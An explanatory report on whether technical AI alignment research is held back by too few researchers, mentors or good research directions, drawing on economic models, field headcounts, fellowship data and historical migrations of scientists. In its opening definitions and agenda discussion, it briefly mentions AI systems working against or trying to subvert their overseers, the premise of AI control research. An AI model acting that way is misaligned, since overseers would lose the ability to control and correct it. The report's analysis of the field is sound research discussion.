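# Is technical alignment research constrained by researchers, mentors or research direction?

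## What would it mean for people, mentors or direction to be the limit?

Technical alignment research is scientific and engineering work on making AI systems, including systems more capable than people, pursue the goals their developers and users intend. The definition in UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, an announcement by the British government's AI Security Institute, also includes avoiding harmful side effects and remaining under human oversight and control. Some researchers work on interpretability, which is the study of a model's inner workings to find out why it acted as it did. Others work on AI control, which looks for ways to get useful work out of a system on the assumption that it is trying to subvert its overseers. Many sources count all this within the wider field of technical AI safety, which in Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI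 safety, 2025* (2025) covers any technical work meant to stop future AI systems from having large unintended harmful effects.

Funding and headcount in technical alignment research are growing fast, and people in the field disagree about what holds it back. Some think it has too few researchers. Others think it has enough willing researchers but too few experienced people to supervise them. A third group thinks neither shortage matters much while nobody knows which problems are worth working on. A funder who believes the field lacks researchers will pay for recruitment, which may be close to useless if the real limit is supervision or direction.

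Four kinds of institution do technical alignment research. The large AI companies have their own teams, though Arb Research estimated that safety staff made up under 5% of the workforce at each of the five companies it compared. Nonprofits include Redwood Research, the Alignment Research Center and LawZero, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded. University researchers come from many departments. UK AISI's first grants went to economists at Yale and MIT and to a Stanford team studying the mathematics of training, among others. Government institutes such as UK AISI fund outside research and have their own researchers.

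Newcomers to the field may be beginners in research or experienced scientists from other disciplines. They usually enter through a fellowship, which pays them to do research for some months under a mentor, an experienced researcher who supervises their project. AI companies run some of these. Anthropic pays its fellows a weekly stipend and about $15,000 a month for computing, and OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot for outside researchers to run from September 2026 to February 2027. MATS, an independent programme in Berkeley and London, publishes more detail than most about its training. Its ideal applicant has done technical research, generally at postgraduate level, and knows the field about as well as someone who has finished an introductory course (MATS, 2026). Fellows spend 10 to 12 weeks full-time on one project. MATS tells them to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, plus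 support from a research manager, a staff member who tracks progress and helps when a project stalls. Fellows write a research plan partway through and present results at the end. Those who do well can apply for a further 6 to 12 months, during which MATS expects them to work much more independently.

Each group of fellows and mentors at MATS shares a research direction, or agenda, which is a line of work with its own problem, methods and reason to expect that success would help. Groups differ in who picks the project within that direction. One mentor group, which builds cybersecurity benchmarks, assigns the topic and lets the fellow decide how to tackle it. In another, dozens of researchers pitch ideas, and the fellows try them out for about a week before stating a preference. So a mentor often supplies a problem as well as supervision. People in the field use the term "research taste" for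 the skill of picking problems and experiments that turn out to be worth the effort. After interviewing 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, MATS described it as perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to teach.

### Binding constraints

Economists have a precise way of asking what holds something back. Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco developed it in *Growth Diagnostics* (2005) for governments of poor countries that can carry out only a few of many possible reforms. They assign each obstacle a number, λ, for the welfare gain from easing it slightly, leaving aside its effects on the other obstacles. The obstacle with the largest λ is the most binding constraint, and they advise governments to address it first.

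The binding constraint on alignment research is the input that would add the most useful progress per extra dollar spent on it, with the other inputs held fixed. In economic terms, this is the input with the highest marginal product per dollar, where marginal product is the extra output from one more unit of an input.

An input can be scarce without being what limits output. Brazil and El Salvador both had low savings and little schooling in the 1990s, so measuring only those quantities would have suggested the same remedy for both. Hausmann and colleagues looked at what each country was willing to pay for them. Brazil offered savers real overnight interest rates above 30% in 1998 and had some of the highest returns to education in Latin America. El Salvador's interest rates were among the lowest in the region, and its banks were lending to firms in neighbouring countries because there was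 too little demand for loans at home. When Salvadorans abroad sent back much more of their earnings, domestic investment barely rose. Low savings therefore limited growth in Brazil but not in El Salvador. Similarly, a shortage of people working on alignment does not establish that adding a few more would help.

### A simple model

Let R be researcher time and M mentor time, both in full-time equivalents (FTE), a unit equal to one person's full-time work, so that two half-time researchers make one FTE. Let q be the share of effort that goes to directions that help. Then

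useful progress = q × F(R, M)

where F turns the two kinds of time into finished research of any sort, useful or not. What matters about F is how far researchers and mentors can stand in for each other. A standard formula, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution or CES function, covers the whole range:

F = (aR^ρ + (1−a)M^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets the relative importance of researcher time, and ρ, which is at most 1, sets how easily one input can replace the other. At ρ = 1 the inputs are perfect substitutes and F is a weighted sum, so enough junior researchers can make up for any shortage of mentors. As ρ falls, the inputs become complements, and each adds less without the other. As ρ goes to minus infinity, F approaches the smaller of R and M, with units chosen so that one unit of mentor time supports one unit of researcher time. Output then depends only on the scarcer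 input, just as the number of bicycles you can build depends on whether frames or pairs of wheels run out first.

Suppose a = ½, with four units of researcher time and one of mentor time. Doubling researcher time raises F by 80% if ρ = 1, by 41% as ρ approaches 0, by 11% if ρ = −1 and by nothing as ρ approaches −∞. Doubling mentor time instead raises F by 20%, 41%, 67% and 100% in the same four cases. So two people who agree on every headcount can still disagree about whom to hire if they differ about ρ. The value of ρ is lower when the researchers are beginners who need weekly guidance, and higher when they are experienced scientists from other fields who can run a project alone once they know the subject.

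Direction enters the formula differently because q multiplies everything else. If q is zero, no number of people or mentors produces anything useful. Doubling q doubles the value of every current and future researcher.

There are good reasons to think q is below 1. Arb Research list many separate agendas and the assumptions behind them, and some of the assumptions conflict. The largest agenda, which they call iterative alignment, adjusts a model's behaviour by training on its outputs, partly on the assumption that a model will find it hard to deceive its trainers without practice. Work on AI control starts from the possibility that early powerful systems are already working against their developers. It may be sensible to fund both, since nobody yet knows which assumption is right, but some of the work will probably turn out to have addressed the wrong problem. The formula is crude because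 it treats a direction as either helping or not, when a well-run project that fails can still guide later work. It also leaves out computing power and the AI agents that now do part of the research, either of which could be scarcer than anything it includes.

### A worked example

Suppose a field has 300 juniors and 60 mentors, and each mentor can take four juniors. A supervised junior produces 1 unit of research a year, and an unsupervised junior produces 0.2. Mentors do no research of their own, and q is 0.2. These figures are invented for the arithmetic. For summer 2026, MATS planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors, which is far fewer than four fellows per mentor.

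The 60 mentors have places for 240 juniors, who produce 240 units of research. The other 60 juniors produce 12 units. A fifth of the 252 total, or 50.4 units, is useful.

| Change | Research produced | Useful output | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 252 | 50.4 | – |
| 10% more juniors (330) | 258 | 51.6 | 2.4% |
| 10% more mentors (66) | 271.2 | 54.2 | 7.6% |
| 10% rise in q (to 0.22) | 252 | 55.4 | 10% |

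Every place with a mentor is taken, so the extra juniors work alone and add little. Each new mentor raises four juniors from 0.2 units to 1.

If the same field had 20 more mentors, for a total of 80, it would be short of juniors instead of mentors. The mentors would have places for 320 juniors, so all 300 would be supervised and useful output would be 60. Adding more mentors would not increase output. Adding 10% more juniors would increase it by about 7%, because only 20 of the 30 new juniors would get a place.

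q is at the top of the table because it multiplies the other numbers, so a 10% rise in q always gives 10% more useful output. The gains from 10% more juniors and 10% more mentors add up to that same 10%. Deciding where to spend money also requires knowing how much each increase would cost.

In the 60-mentor field, an extra junior adds 0.04 units of useful output and an extra mentor adds 0.64, so adding a mentor is the better choice only if it takes less than sixteen times the resources of adding a junior. A mentor's salary is a small part of the resources required. A researcher who starts to mentor does less research, which the example ignores. Changing the size of a research effort quickly also costs more than doing it gradually; economists call the difference an adjustment cost. Raising q from 0.2 to 0.22 adds as much useful output as 126 more unsupervised juniors or about eight more mentors,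 but nobody can buy that increase directly. It might take a few months of careful thought by the right person, or ten years of failed projects.

### Signs of each constraint

None of the quantities in the model can be looked up, so we have to diagnose the limit from indirect evidence. In *The Why and How of Growth Diagnostics*, Rodrik (2013) argued that if an explanation is correct, certain signals must be present. He looked mainly at prices, and at what happens when the supply of one input changes for an unrelated reason. For alignment research, the three explanations predict different signals.

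| If this binds | Expect to see | Expect when supply changes |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Well-paid posts and supervised places stay empty; mentors have time to spare | A new group of juniors soon finds supervised work, and output rises with it |
| Mentors | Qualified applicants queue; employers hire only people who can direct themselves | One mentor's departure stalls several projects; more juniors lengthen the queue |
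| Direction | Papers multiply without agreement that the main problems are nearer solution | More juniors and more mentors together produce more papers of the same kind |

In practice, the signs are harder to read. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published evidence on hiring, reports that many technical fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, which suggests a shortage of mentors, but also that many of them take fewer people than they have room for, which suggests a shortage of researchers. Both can be true if programmes judge most applicants too weak to be worth a mentor's time. Tracking the people who narrowly missed a place would help separate the two explanations. Mentors are the limit if those people do good work once someone supervises them, and suitable researchers are the limit if they don't. High rejection rates can also reflect a shortage of money. UK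 AISI received more than 800 applications and funded 60, but we can't tell from that ratio alone whether the other applicants had mentors or good ideas.

Direction is the hardest of the three limits to diagnose. Salaries give some clue to the scarcity of researchers and mentors, but a good research problem has no market price, and the usual measures of output include F but not q. For example, more than 80% of fellows in earlier groups at Anthropic produced papers. That is good evidence that the programme teaches newcomers to finish research, but the figure would be the same whether q were 0.1 or 0.9.

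A wrong diagnosis can do harm as well as waste money. In Rodrik's account, when a country lacks savings, making investment more attractive mostly raises interest rates. In a field short of mentors, a recruitment campaign would similarly increase competition for mentors' time, and many of the people it attracted would be left without a mentor.

### Several limits at once

In the model, more than one input can be scarce at once. If the example field has 75 mentors, its 300 places exactly match its 300 juniors. Another mentor then adds nothing and another junior adds only 0.04 units, but a mentor together with four juniors adds 0.8. Testing the inputs one at a time would therefore suggest that neither matters much. For any finite value of ρ in the CES formula, both inputs always have some marginal product, and the "binding" constraint is only the one with the best return at the moment. Easing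 it makes another more pressing. In Hausmann and colleagues' reading of the Dominican Republic's history, modest reforms set off more than a decade of fast growth, until weak institutions, which were tolerable at first, probably became the limit.

Mentors and direction are also hard to separate. If mentors choose most of the projects, a mentor with good taste raises both q and the number of supervised juniors, while one with poor taste has four people working on the wrong problems. An apparent shortage of mentors may then be a shortage of good taste, which a count of senior staff would not detect.

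The answer can also differ from one organisation to the next. Suppose the example field is split between two organisations. The first has 40 mentors and 100 juniors, so 60 of its 160 places are empty. The second has 20 mentors and 200 juniors, 120 of whom work alone. The totals are still 60 and 300, but useful output falls from 50.4 to 40.8. The first organisation would correctly report a shortage of juniors, and the second a shortage of mentors. Santos and Hani, in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, make a similar distinction between a country that lacks skills and one that has skilled people whom the firms that need them cannot reach. In the second kind of country, more training does little for those firms. In the interviews by MATS, most technical organisations lacked senior people to supervise juniors, but some larger ones were limited by none of the three,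 because they had the capacity to grow and internal rules on headcount kept them from using it.

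## How large is the field, and what do its employers say they lack?

Stephen McAleese estimated in 2022 that about 300 full-time equivalents (FTEs) worked on technical AI safety. His *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates about 600 FTEs at 67 active organisations. Both totals include people who test models for dangerous abilities or defend them against attack, as well as people working on alignment.

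McAleese looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and recent work before making an "intuitive guess" at its size. The estimates are 50 FTEs for UK AISI, 40 for Anthropic, 30 for Google DeepMind and 15 for OpenAI. The company figures look low. One reader put Google DeepMind's safety team above 40, and McAleese accepted that the companies might have outgrown the estimates. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, counted about 18 technical FTEs there where McAleese had 10, and added that many Chinese groups were missing. Another reader noticed that the new count had raised the figures for past years, and inferred from the size of the revisions that the current total might also be 50 to 100% too low, which would put the true number between 900 and 1,200. McAleese thought the revisions came from a longer list of organisations and a change of method.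 There is also some overcounting, because about 48 of the FTEs are at MATS, Constellation and the London Initiative for AI Safety, which train or host researchers as well as employing them.

The growth rate is less certain than the total. Growth from 300 to 600 in three years is about 26% a year, while the curve that McAleese fitted rises by 21% a year. But McAleese counted every organisation at its present size from its founding, so Google DeepMind's 30 safety researchers all appear in 2010. This inflates the early years and makes growth look slower than it was, because the curve reflects the founding of new organisations but not hiring by existing ones.

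### Counting papers

In 2026 a project with a small grant from BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, counted papers instead of people. It used a language model to sort all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) into safety, two neighbouring topics and everything else, based on their titles and abstracts. The model labelled 2,328 as safety papers.

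| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

Between 2022 and 2025, McAleese's headcount of the field doubled, while the number of safety papers rose more than fifteenfold. If the people McAleese counted had written all the papers, their output per person would have risen almost eightfold. It is more likely that most of the papers came from people McAleese didn't count.

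The project's second stage supports this. It searched the full text of the safety papers for links to known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. Between 2019 and 2026, papers with such a link rose from 5 to 150, and papers without one rose from 4 to 804, counting only the 2026 papers with available text. With only nine papers in 2019, these counts are more informative than the percentages. The search missed perhaps a tenth of affiliations, which would barely change the result.

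So most of the growth has come from ordinary machine-learning researchers, largely in universities, who have taken up safety topics or now describe their existing work in safety terms. Nobody has measured how much of the growth is only relabeling. The boundary between safety and, say, reliability research is fuzzy, and a 2025 paper on tricking chatbots may have had a close equivalent in 2019 on tricking image classifiers.

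Not all of the 2,328 papers are about alignment specifically. Interpretability is the largest subfield, with 657 papers, followed by training models to behave as intended, with 457. Another 783 papers, a third of the total, deal with attacks on models and defences against them. Much of that work aims to stop users from misusing a system, which is a different problem from giving the system the right goals. Excluding the papers on attacks and defences, along with those on dangerous-capability tests, monitoring, policy and a few smaller topics, leaves 1,353.

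The count also misses some safety research. It includes only nine papers on AI control over eight years, although Redwood Research alone has about ten people working on AI control. The project did not cover preprints, workshop papers, reports or blog posts, where a lot of safety research appears.

Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that run programmes for people entering AI safety, estimated in spring 2026 that the field had a few thousand researchers, several times McAleese's total for 2025. All three figures can be roughly right because they measure different things. McAleese's is the best guide to how many people at dedicated organisations could supervise a newcomer. The paper count shows that a much larger group of trained scientists already publishes on nearby problems. If alignment is short of researchers, then, it is short of people with particular skills or interests, since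 the number of people able to write a safety paper has grown greatly.

### Fellowship places

Fellowships have grown faster than permanent jobs. Kairos and Constellation expected about 20 research fellowships, covering both technical and policy work, to take 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026. If every fellowship ran full-time for 10 to 12 weeks, like the first stage of MATS, that would be 385 to 575 FTEs, close to McAleese's figure for all technical safety organisations combined. The real number is lower if some programmes are part-time, and people who do two fellowships in a year count twice.

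MATS has grown from 15 participants to 175, according to the podcast BlueDot Stories, and plans to grow tenfold again. Applications have grown even faster. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first open round, and later accepted 4.3%, according to a figure given in the discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025). Ryan Kidd of MATS, who wrote that essay, reported that applications from would-be fellows were growing 1.8-fold a year and applications from would-be mentors 2.2-fold, while the number of people doing research grew only 1.25-fold.

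Kidd uses these numbers to argue that the field needs more founders to create jobs. They also give some reason to doubt that mentors are the limit. If the number of people offering to mentor is growing faster than the number who want to be mentored, a shortage of mentors at MATS should be easing, unless most of the new volunteers aren't good enough. The growth rates alone don't show which is happening, but they do suggest that the tightest constraint comes after the fellowship, when people look for permanent jobs.

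### What employers told MATS

In interviews in late 2025, MATS Research found a shortage of senior supervisors even at organisations that had money to hire. A senior researcher can take on only a few juniors before the quality of supervision drops, so organisations look for people who can set their own agenda and work almost alone from the first week. A bad hire hurts them because it uses up supervision they can't replace.

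This caution also affects which evidence employers trust. They give less weight to credentials, interviews and even publications than to having worked with someone, or to a strong recommendation from a colleague whose judgement they know. They find references from professors of little use because professors tend to praise all their students. Some employers told MATS that a three-month fellowship is too short to separate independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, purely for assessment, so that they could see four or five times as many candidates. Both groups complain that they can't tell who is good. More applicants won't fix that, and neither will more mentors unless the mentors also write honest assessments.

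AI companies separate research on new safety methods from the engineering needed to add those methods to a product without making it worse at coding or following instructions. They fill the engineering roles mostly from their own staff, who already know the company's systems, and people straight out of a fellowship are rarely candidates. A company could therefore badly need safety engineers and still have no use for most of the people a fellowship trains.

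MATS sorts the people employers want into three types. Iterators run experiments quickly within an existing agenda, connectors come up with new agendas, and amplifiers manage projects and people so that others get more done. In the model, hiring iterators increases R, good connectors increase q, and amplifiers help the same mentors support more researchers.

These types come from earlier interviews. In early 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues spoke to 31 people, for 30 minutes to two hours each, for *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*. The safety teams at the large AI companies most wanted iterators, to work through a backlog of experiments. Organisations with fewer than ten staff also wanted iterators most. Those with 10 to 30 staff put amplifiers first, probably because a founder can no longer manage everybody at that size, but they may still have needed more iterators in total. One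 estimate, made in discussion of the report, was that new teams would need one or two amplifiers for every five to ten iterators.

By late 2025, iterators were still the people employers most wanted to hire immediately. But a majority of the technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI agents took over more of the everyday experiments. This was a forecast, and MATS had not formally checked how well employers' 2024 answers had held up. If the forecast is right, programmes that spend two years training iterators will produce them just as demand shifts towards connectors.

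Interviews with employers are a poor way to find out whether a field lacks direction. People with new agendas often start organisations instead of applying to them, and most safety organisations begin with one such person and hire everyone else to carry out the idea. Employers would therefore report little demand for connectors even if the field badly needed them. Employers also describe what they need for the work they already do, so a laboratory pursuing a hopeless agenda could sincerely want more iterators to work through a long backlog of experiments. MATS Research acknowledged a version of this problem, suggesting that training people who set agendas may be worth more to the field than adding people to existing agendas.

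### Generalists

Kairos and Constellation think the main shortage is of generalists rather than researchers. By generalists they mean programme managers, founders, chiefs of staff and others who can run a project from start to finish. They base this on two years of running training programmes and on conversations with about 30 senior leaders. In their experience, a research vacancy attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a generalist vacancy may attract hundreds of applicants but at most five who meet the basic requirements.

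Kairos and Constellation blame the training available. They counted about 20 fellowships for researchers and about seven for everyone else, with around 300 places across those seven. A beginner who wants to do research can take a sequence of courses and fellowships, each of which gives the next employer something to judge them by. Someone who would make a good programme manager has no such route, and often trains as a researcher for lack of an alternative. Kairos and Constellation also thought that the field was getting less from each additional researcher, particularly outside the top 10% of research talent.

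If that last claim is right, it considerably weakens the case for more research fellowships. But it is based on the judgement of people in the field, not on any measurement of what researchers inside and outside the top tenth produce. It would also be hard to act on, because employers have trouble identifying the top tenth in advance.

Kairos and Constellation called generalists the "binding constraint". They meant partly that generalists are harder to find than researchers, and partly that a shortage of generalists limits the field's ability to turn money and ideas into impact more than a shortage of researchers does. The second point is close to the economic meaning of the term, but it rests on their own models, which they did not set out. They also declined to make a strong claim about whether generalists or researchers have more impact. Their evidence was mostly about how hard generalists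 are to hire, which doesn't show which shortage limits the field more, because an organisation might search for a year for the right chief of staff and then find that its research goes on much as before.

Generalists could plausibly make a large difference, because a good research manager lets each mentor supervise more people and a founder creates new jobs. Kidd similarly attributes the exclusive job market to a lack of founders, field-builders and grantmakers. In the example field with 60 mentors, 60 juniors worked unsupervised. If better management let each mentor take five juniors instead of four, all 300 juniors would have a mentor, and useful output would rise from 50.4 to 60 with no new mentors or researchers.

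Employers may be partly responsible for the shortage of generalists. Kairos and Constellation accept that an experienced outsider can handle finance or law, but want people in programme and general management to know AI safety well and care about its aims. That requirement rules out most people who have managed large projects in other fields. One person with long experience of hiring, answering a similar complaint, defended it by arguing that technical people can learn to manage, while managers rarely learn enough of the technical side to set priorities. If so, many future generalists will have to come from research, and recruiting fewer researchers would eventually make the shortage worse.

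### Hiring at METR

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is the clearest case of an employer short of people rather than money. The Berkeley nonprofit measures what AI systems can do on their own and what risks follow, which is technical AI safety work but mostly not alignment research. Its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider in mid-2026 that METR could raise the money to become many times larger but was held back by the supply of people. Neev Parikh, a researcher there, said the shortage limited how many questions METR could study, especially about how models reason internally, and that he would be glad to see the whole field grow tenfold. Both remarks appear in 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of the Business Insider article.

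METR's pay has also risen. Jobera's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), a copy of a March 2026 METR advertisement, lists a range of $285,548 to $503,116. In 2024 METR offered research scientists between $158,000 and $365,000. The two jobs may not match exactly, but if they are comparable, the bottom of the range rose by about 80% in two years and the top by nearly 40%. METR barely grew during roughly the second of those years. McAleese put it at 31 FTEs in 2025, and it had 35 staff when Barnes spoke.

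Rising pay and little growth in staff are consistent with a shortage of suitable people. However, very high offers are not new, as another METR advertisement in 2024 already went up to $555,000. Ottenheimer (2026), in *METR DFIR Role*, quotes a range reaching $578,583 for a specialist in investigating cyberattacks, whose skills are expensive in any industry. METR also recruits from the same people as the AI companies and advertises salaries to match theirs, but its president, Chris Painter, pointed out that it can't offer shares. Part of the apparent shortage of safety researchers may come from competition with employers whose shares could make their staff rich.

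METR's difficulty hiring is good evidence that experienced researchers are scarce, but much weaker evidence for recruiting beginners. Its selection process can include a coding test, take-home work, technical interviews and about two days in the office, and at $500,000 a year it is probably not looking for new graduates. Barnes's answer also does not distinguish a lack of researchers from a lack of mentors, because the people METR wants are often the same ones other organisations need as supervisors. If METR hires such a person from another safety group, the field does not grow.

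### A shortage and a queue at the same time

METR can't find people to hire, yet fellowships reject more than 90% of applicants. The interviews at MATS suggest how both can be true.

Suppose a junior researcher would add 10 units of research a week but need four hours of a senior colleague's time. If the senior colleague could otherwise produce 2 units an hour, the employer gives up 8 units to gain 10, and the hire is worthwhile. If the senior colleague could produce 3 units an hour, the employer gives up 12 and should not hire the junior. It should still hire an independent researcher who adds the same 10 units but needs only one hour of supervision, because it then gives up only 3. Such an employer will reject many competent juniors, leave the post open for months and complain about a lack of talent. Its shortage of independent researchers results from a shortage of supervision, and it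 would hire some of the juniors it rejected if its senior staff had more time.

Poor information makes this worse. Suppose 50 of 1,000 applicants are good enough, and a test classifies 90% of both groups correctly, those who are good enough and those who aren't. It passes 45 of the good applicants and 95 of the others, so about two-thirds of those who pass aren't good enough. Doubling the number of applicants doubles the work of testing and leaves that fraction the same. A personal recommendation is so valuable in these conditions because it can identify some of the 45.

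Acceptance rates also make places look scarcer than they are, because one person can apply to several programmes. If 2,000 people each apply to five programmes with 500 places between them, the programmes receive 10,000 applications and can accept only 5%, but a quarter of the people still get a place. Nobody seems to have published how many different people apply to safety fellowships, and without that number an acceptance rate of 4% is weak evidence of how much talent goes unused.

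Some of the people waiting to enter the field are already experienced. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 professionals who were seriously trying to move into the field and seven people who lead organisations or run talent programmes. It argues that people from other disciplines have answered the field's call, and that the problem is what happens to them next. The sample can't show how common such people are, since most of the professionals got in touch after reading an earlier article on the subject. But if experienced scientists are struggling to get in, part of the shortage comes from failing to recognise or retrain people who would soon need little supervision.

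Of the three possible limits, the interviews give the strongest evidence for a shortage of mentors. Some research vacancies draw dozens of qualified applicants, and some employers will hire only people who can direct themselves. Both are signs of a mentor shortage. METR's experience also fits a shortage of experienced researchers. It would be strange for well-funded employers to reject so many trained juniors if they lacked juniors. The interviews contain almost nothing about research direction, for the reasons already given, so they shouldn't count as evidence that direction is fine.

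### Who reports the shortages

Most of these claims come from organisations that supply the kind of person they say is missing.

| Source | Basis | What is scarce | Its own part in the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| yams and colleagues, 2024 | 31 interviews | Iterators, then amplifiers at growing organisations | Wrote for MATS, which trains researchers |
| MATS Research, late 2025 | 23 interviews | Senior supervisors and independent researchers | Provides mentors and training |
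| Kidd, 2025 | MATS figures and experience | Founders and people who build up the field | Is a founder himself |
| Kairos and Constellation, 2026 | About 30 conversations | Generalists | Were launching a programme for generalists |
| Barnes, 2026 | Her own organisation | People for METR | Was hiring |

Kairos and Constellation argued that generalists are scarce while announcing a residency for 15 to 30 of them. Kidd disclosed his own conflict of interest. The claims may still be true, because people who believe generalists are scarce have good reason to start a programme for them, and people who run programmes see far more candidates than anyone else does. But training organisations rarely have a reason to report that their graduates are not needed.

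The most credible parts of this evidence are the ones that don't help the organisation reporting them. MATS would gain from reporting simply that employers want more juniors, but it told its readers and funders that employers often can't absorb the juniors they already have, and that three months is often too short to show whether a fellow can work independently.

The agreement between these reports is also weaker evidence than it looks. McAleese's list has only 67 active technical organisations, so interviewers who each speak to 20 or 30 senior people are likely to reach many of the same people. Both MATS studies summarise impressions without counting who said what, and the 2024 interviews were anonymous, so a reader can't tell whether an opinion came from three organisations or twenty. The repeated finding that supervision is scarce may come from people in a small field repeating what they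 have heard from each other.

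## How much do newcomers add to a field?

Interviews with employers can show whom they want to hire, but not how much an extra researcher would add. The best evidence on that comes from other sciences, where economists have studied natural experiments in which many scientists entered a field for reasons unrelated to how the field was doing. Two well-known cases had opposite results. Soviet mathematicians who moved to the United States after 1992 mostly displaced Americans, while German Jewish chemists who fled there in the 1930s brought about a large increase in invention.

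### A few people produce much of the output

Most researchers produce little and a few produce a great deal. Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, examined the records of 29,392 American mathematicians. From 1978 to 1991, the average mathematician published 6.7 papers, the median published three and the most prolific published 232. Citations were even more uneven, with an average of 110, a median of 20 and a maximum above 20,000.

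Papers by alignment fellows show a similar pattern. In its call for summer 2026 applicants, MATS reported that its fellows had co-authored more than 150 papers, with over 7,400 citations and an h-index of 37. An h-index of 37 means that no more than 37 of the papers have over 37 citations each, so about three-quarters have fewer than the average of about 49. Some are too new to have collected many.

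If progress is the sum of everyone's work, doubling the number of researchers doubles progress, provided that newcomers are as able as existing researchers and have the same support. If progress depends mainly on the best researcher, the gain from doubling depends on how quickly people become rarer as ability increases.

Suppose researchers' contributions follow a normal distribution, as people's heights do. The share of people more than x standard deviations above the mean then falls roughly as e^(−x²/2). The best of n people will be near the level that one person in n exceeds, so setting this share equal to 1/n puts the best person about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean. Under a power law, the share of people who contribute more than x times the minimum is x^(−α), which falls much more slowly. The same step then puts the best person at about n^(1/α) times the minimum.

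The table applies these formulas to McAleese's estimate that technical AI safety grew from 300 people in 2022 to 600 in 2025. It also includes a log-normal distribution, which arises when a result depends on several skills multiplied together.

| Distribution of contributions | Best of 300 | Best of 600 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (standard deviations above the mean) | 3.4 | 3.6 | 6% |
| Log-normal with σ = 1 (multiples of the median) | 29 | 36 | 22% |
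| Power law with α = 3 (multiples of the minimum) | 6.7 | 8.4 | 26% |
| Power law with α = 2 (multiples of the minimum) | 17 | 24 | 41% |

It is hard to tell which row fits alignment. Counts of papers and citations reflect luck, good co-authors and a good first job as well as ability, so they probably overstate how much people differ in ability. The 6% for a normal distribution can understate what newcomers add, because doubling the field still doubles the number of people above any fixed standard. If alignment needs 20 excellent researchers more than it needs one genius, doubling the field is worth a lot under any of these distributions.

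All the figures assume that later entrants are as able as earlier ones, but the people who joined when the field was small and obscure may have been unusually suited to it. Suppose that α is 2 and the second 300 people contribute half as much as the first 300. The second group would then include only as many people above any high standard as 75 people from the first group would. Doubling the field would raise the best contribution by 12% instead of 41%, and the total by 50% instead of 100%. Later entrants could also be better, since MATS now chooses from far more applicants than it did in 2022, but only if it can identify the best ones.

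### Soviet mathematicians in America

For most of the twentieth century, Soviet mathematicians had little contact with American ones, and the two countries specialised in different areas. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians wrote 40% more papers than Americans on integral equations, but only 6% as many on statistics. When the Soviet Union collapsed, about 1,050 of its mathematicians emigrated, including 336 to the United States. Those 336 were exceptionally good, averaging 27 papers each between 1992 and 2008, against 7 for the Americans already there.

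Almost no one had expected the Soviet Union to collapse, so American mathematicians had not chosen their specialties with Soviet competition in mind. Borjas and Doran could therefore compare those who worked on the same subjects as the Soviet mathematicians with those who didn't, before and after 1992. If immigrants with new ideas make the people around them more productive, the Americans in Soviet specialties should have gained the most.

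An American whose mix of subjects perfectly matched the Soviet mix would have published 0.13 fewer papers a year than one whose subjects were unrelated to it. Over 17 years that adds up to 2.2 papers, or about a third of the American average. Most Americans lost much less than that, because few came close to a perfect match. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the average for Americans who supervised doctoral students was 0.09.

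The quarter of American mathematicians most exposed to the newcomers published about a fifth fewer papers that ranked in the most-cited tenth. Exposed mathematicians also became more likely to stop publishing, especially those less than ten years into their careers. Exposed Americans who wrote papers with an émigré produced highly cited papers at the same rate as before.

The field's measured output hardly changed when 336 outstanding mathematicians joined it. Borjas and Doran used the Americans' earlier records to predict that, without the influx, the Americans would have published 9,482 papers a year from 1992 to 1999. The Americans actually published 8,875 a year and the émigrés 371, for a combined total slightly below the prediction. A different method, covering the years to 2008, put the combined total 284 papers a year above the prediction, a difference small enough to be chance.

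Jobs are a large part of the explanation. Between 1990 and 1994, mathematics departments that grant doctorates increased their full-time faculty from 6,008 to 6,147, a rise of only 2%. Harvard's president and the chairman of its mathematics department asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians settle in America, and all refused. Journals had limited space too. Borjas and Doran compared countries and found larger losses where more émigrés had arrived and where mathematicians had published more in international journals.

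The limit on journal space also makes the study a weaker measure of progress, because if journals print a fixed number of papers, the total can't rise however much the newcomers contribute. A better test is whether the papers became more valuable, and citations give only weak evidence that they did. Some of the benefit may not show up in either count. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Americans began to cite old Soviet papers about 40% more than expected from the earlier trend. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when a Soviet visitor told him that the visitor's colleagues at home had done a lot of work on such problems.

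### German chemists in America

In April 1933 the Nazi government ordered the dismissal of Jewish civil servants, including university professors. By 1941 German and Austrian universities had dismissed 93 of their 535 academic chemists, and 26 of them later worked in the United States. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013), in *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, measured how American patenting changed in the émigrés' fields.

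One study compared the 60 technology classes in which émigré German chemists held American patents with 106 classes in which only other German chemists did. After 1933, American inventors took out about 75 more patents per class each year in the émigrés' fields than the comparison predicts, an increase of 31%. This figure excludes the émigrés' own patents.

The émigrés might have moved into fields that were about to grow anyway. Moser and colleagues therefore made a second estimate using the fields in which the dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, when they had no reason to choose work for its prospects in America. This method gave an increase of 71%. The simpler comparison may have been too low because, according to historical accounts, American prejudice kept Jewish chemists out of some of the most promising fields.

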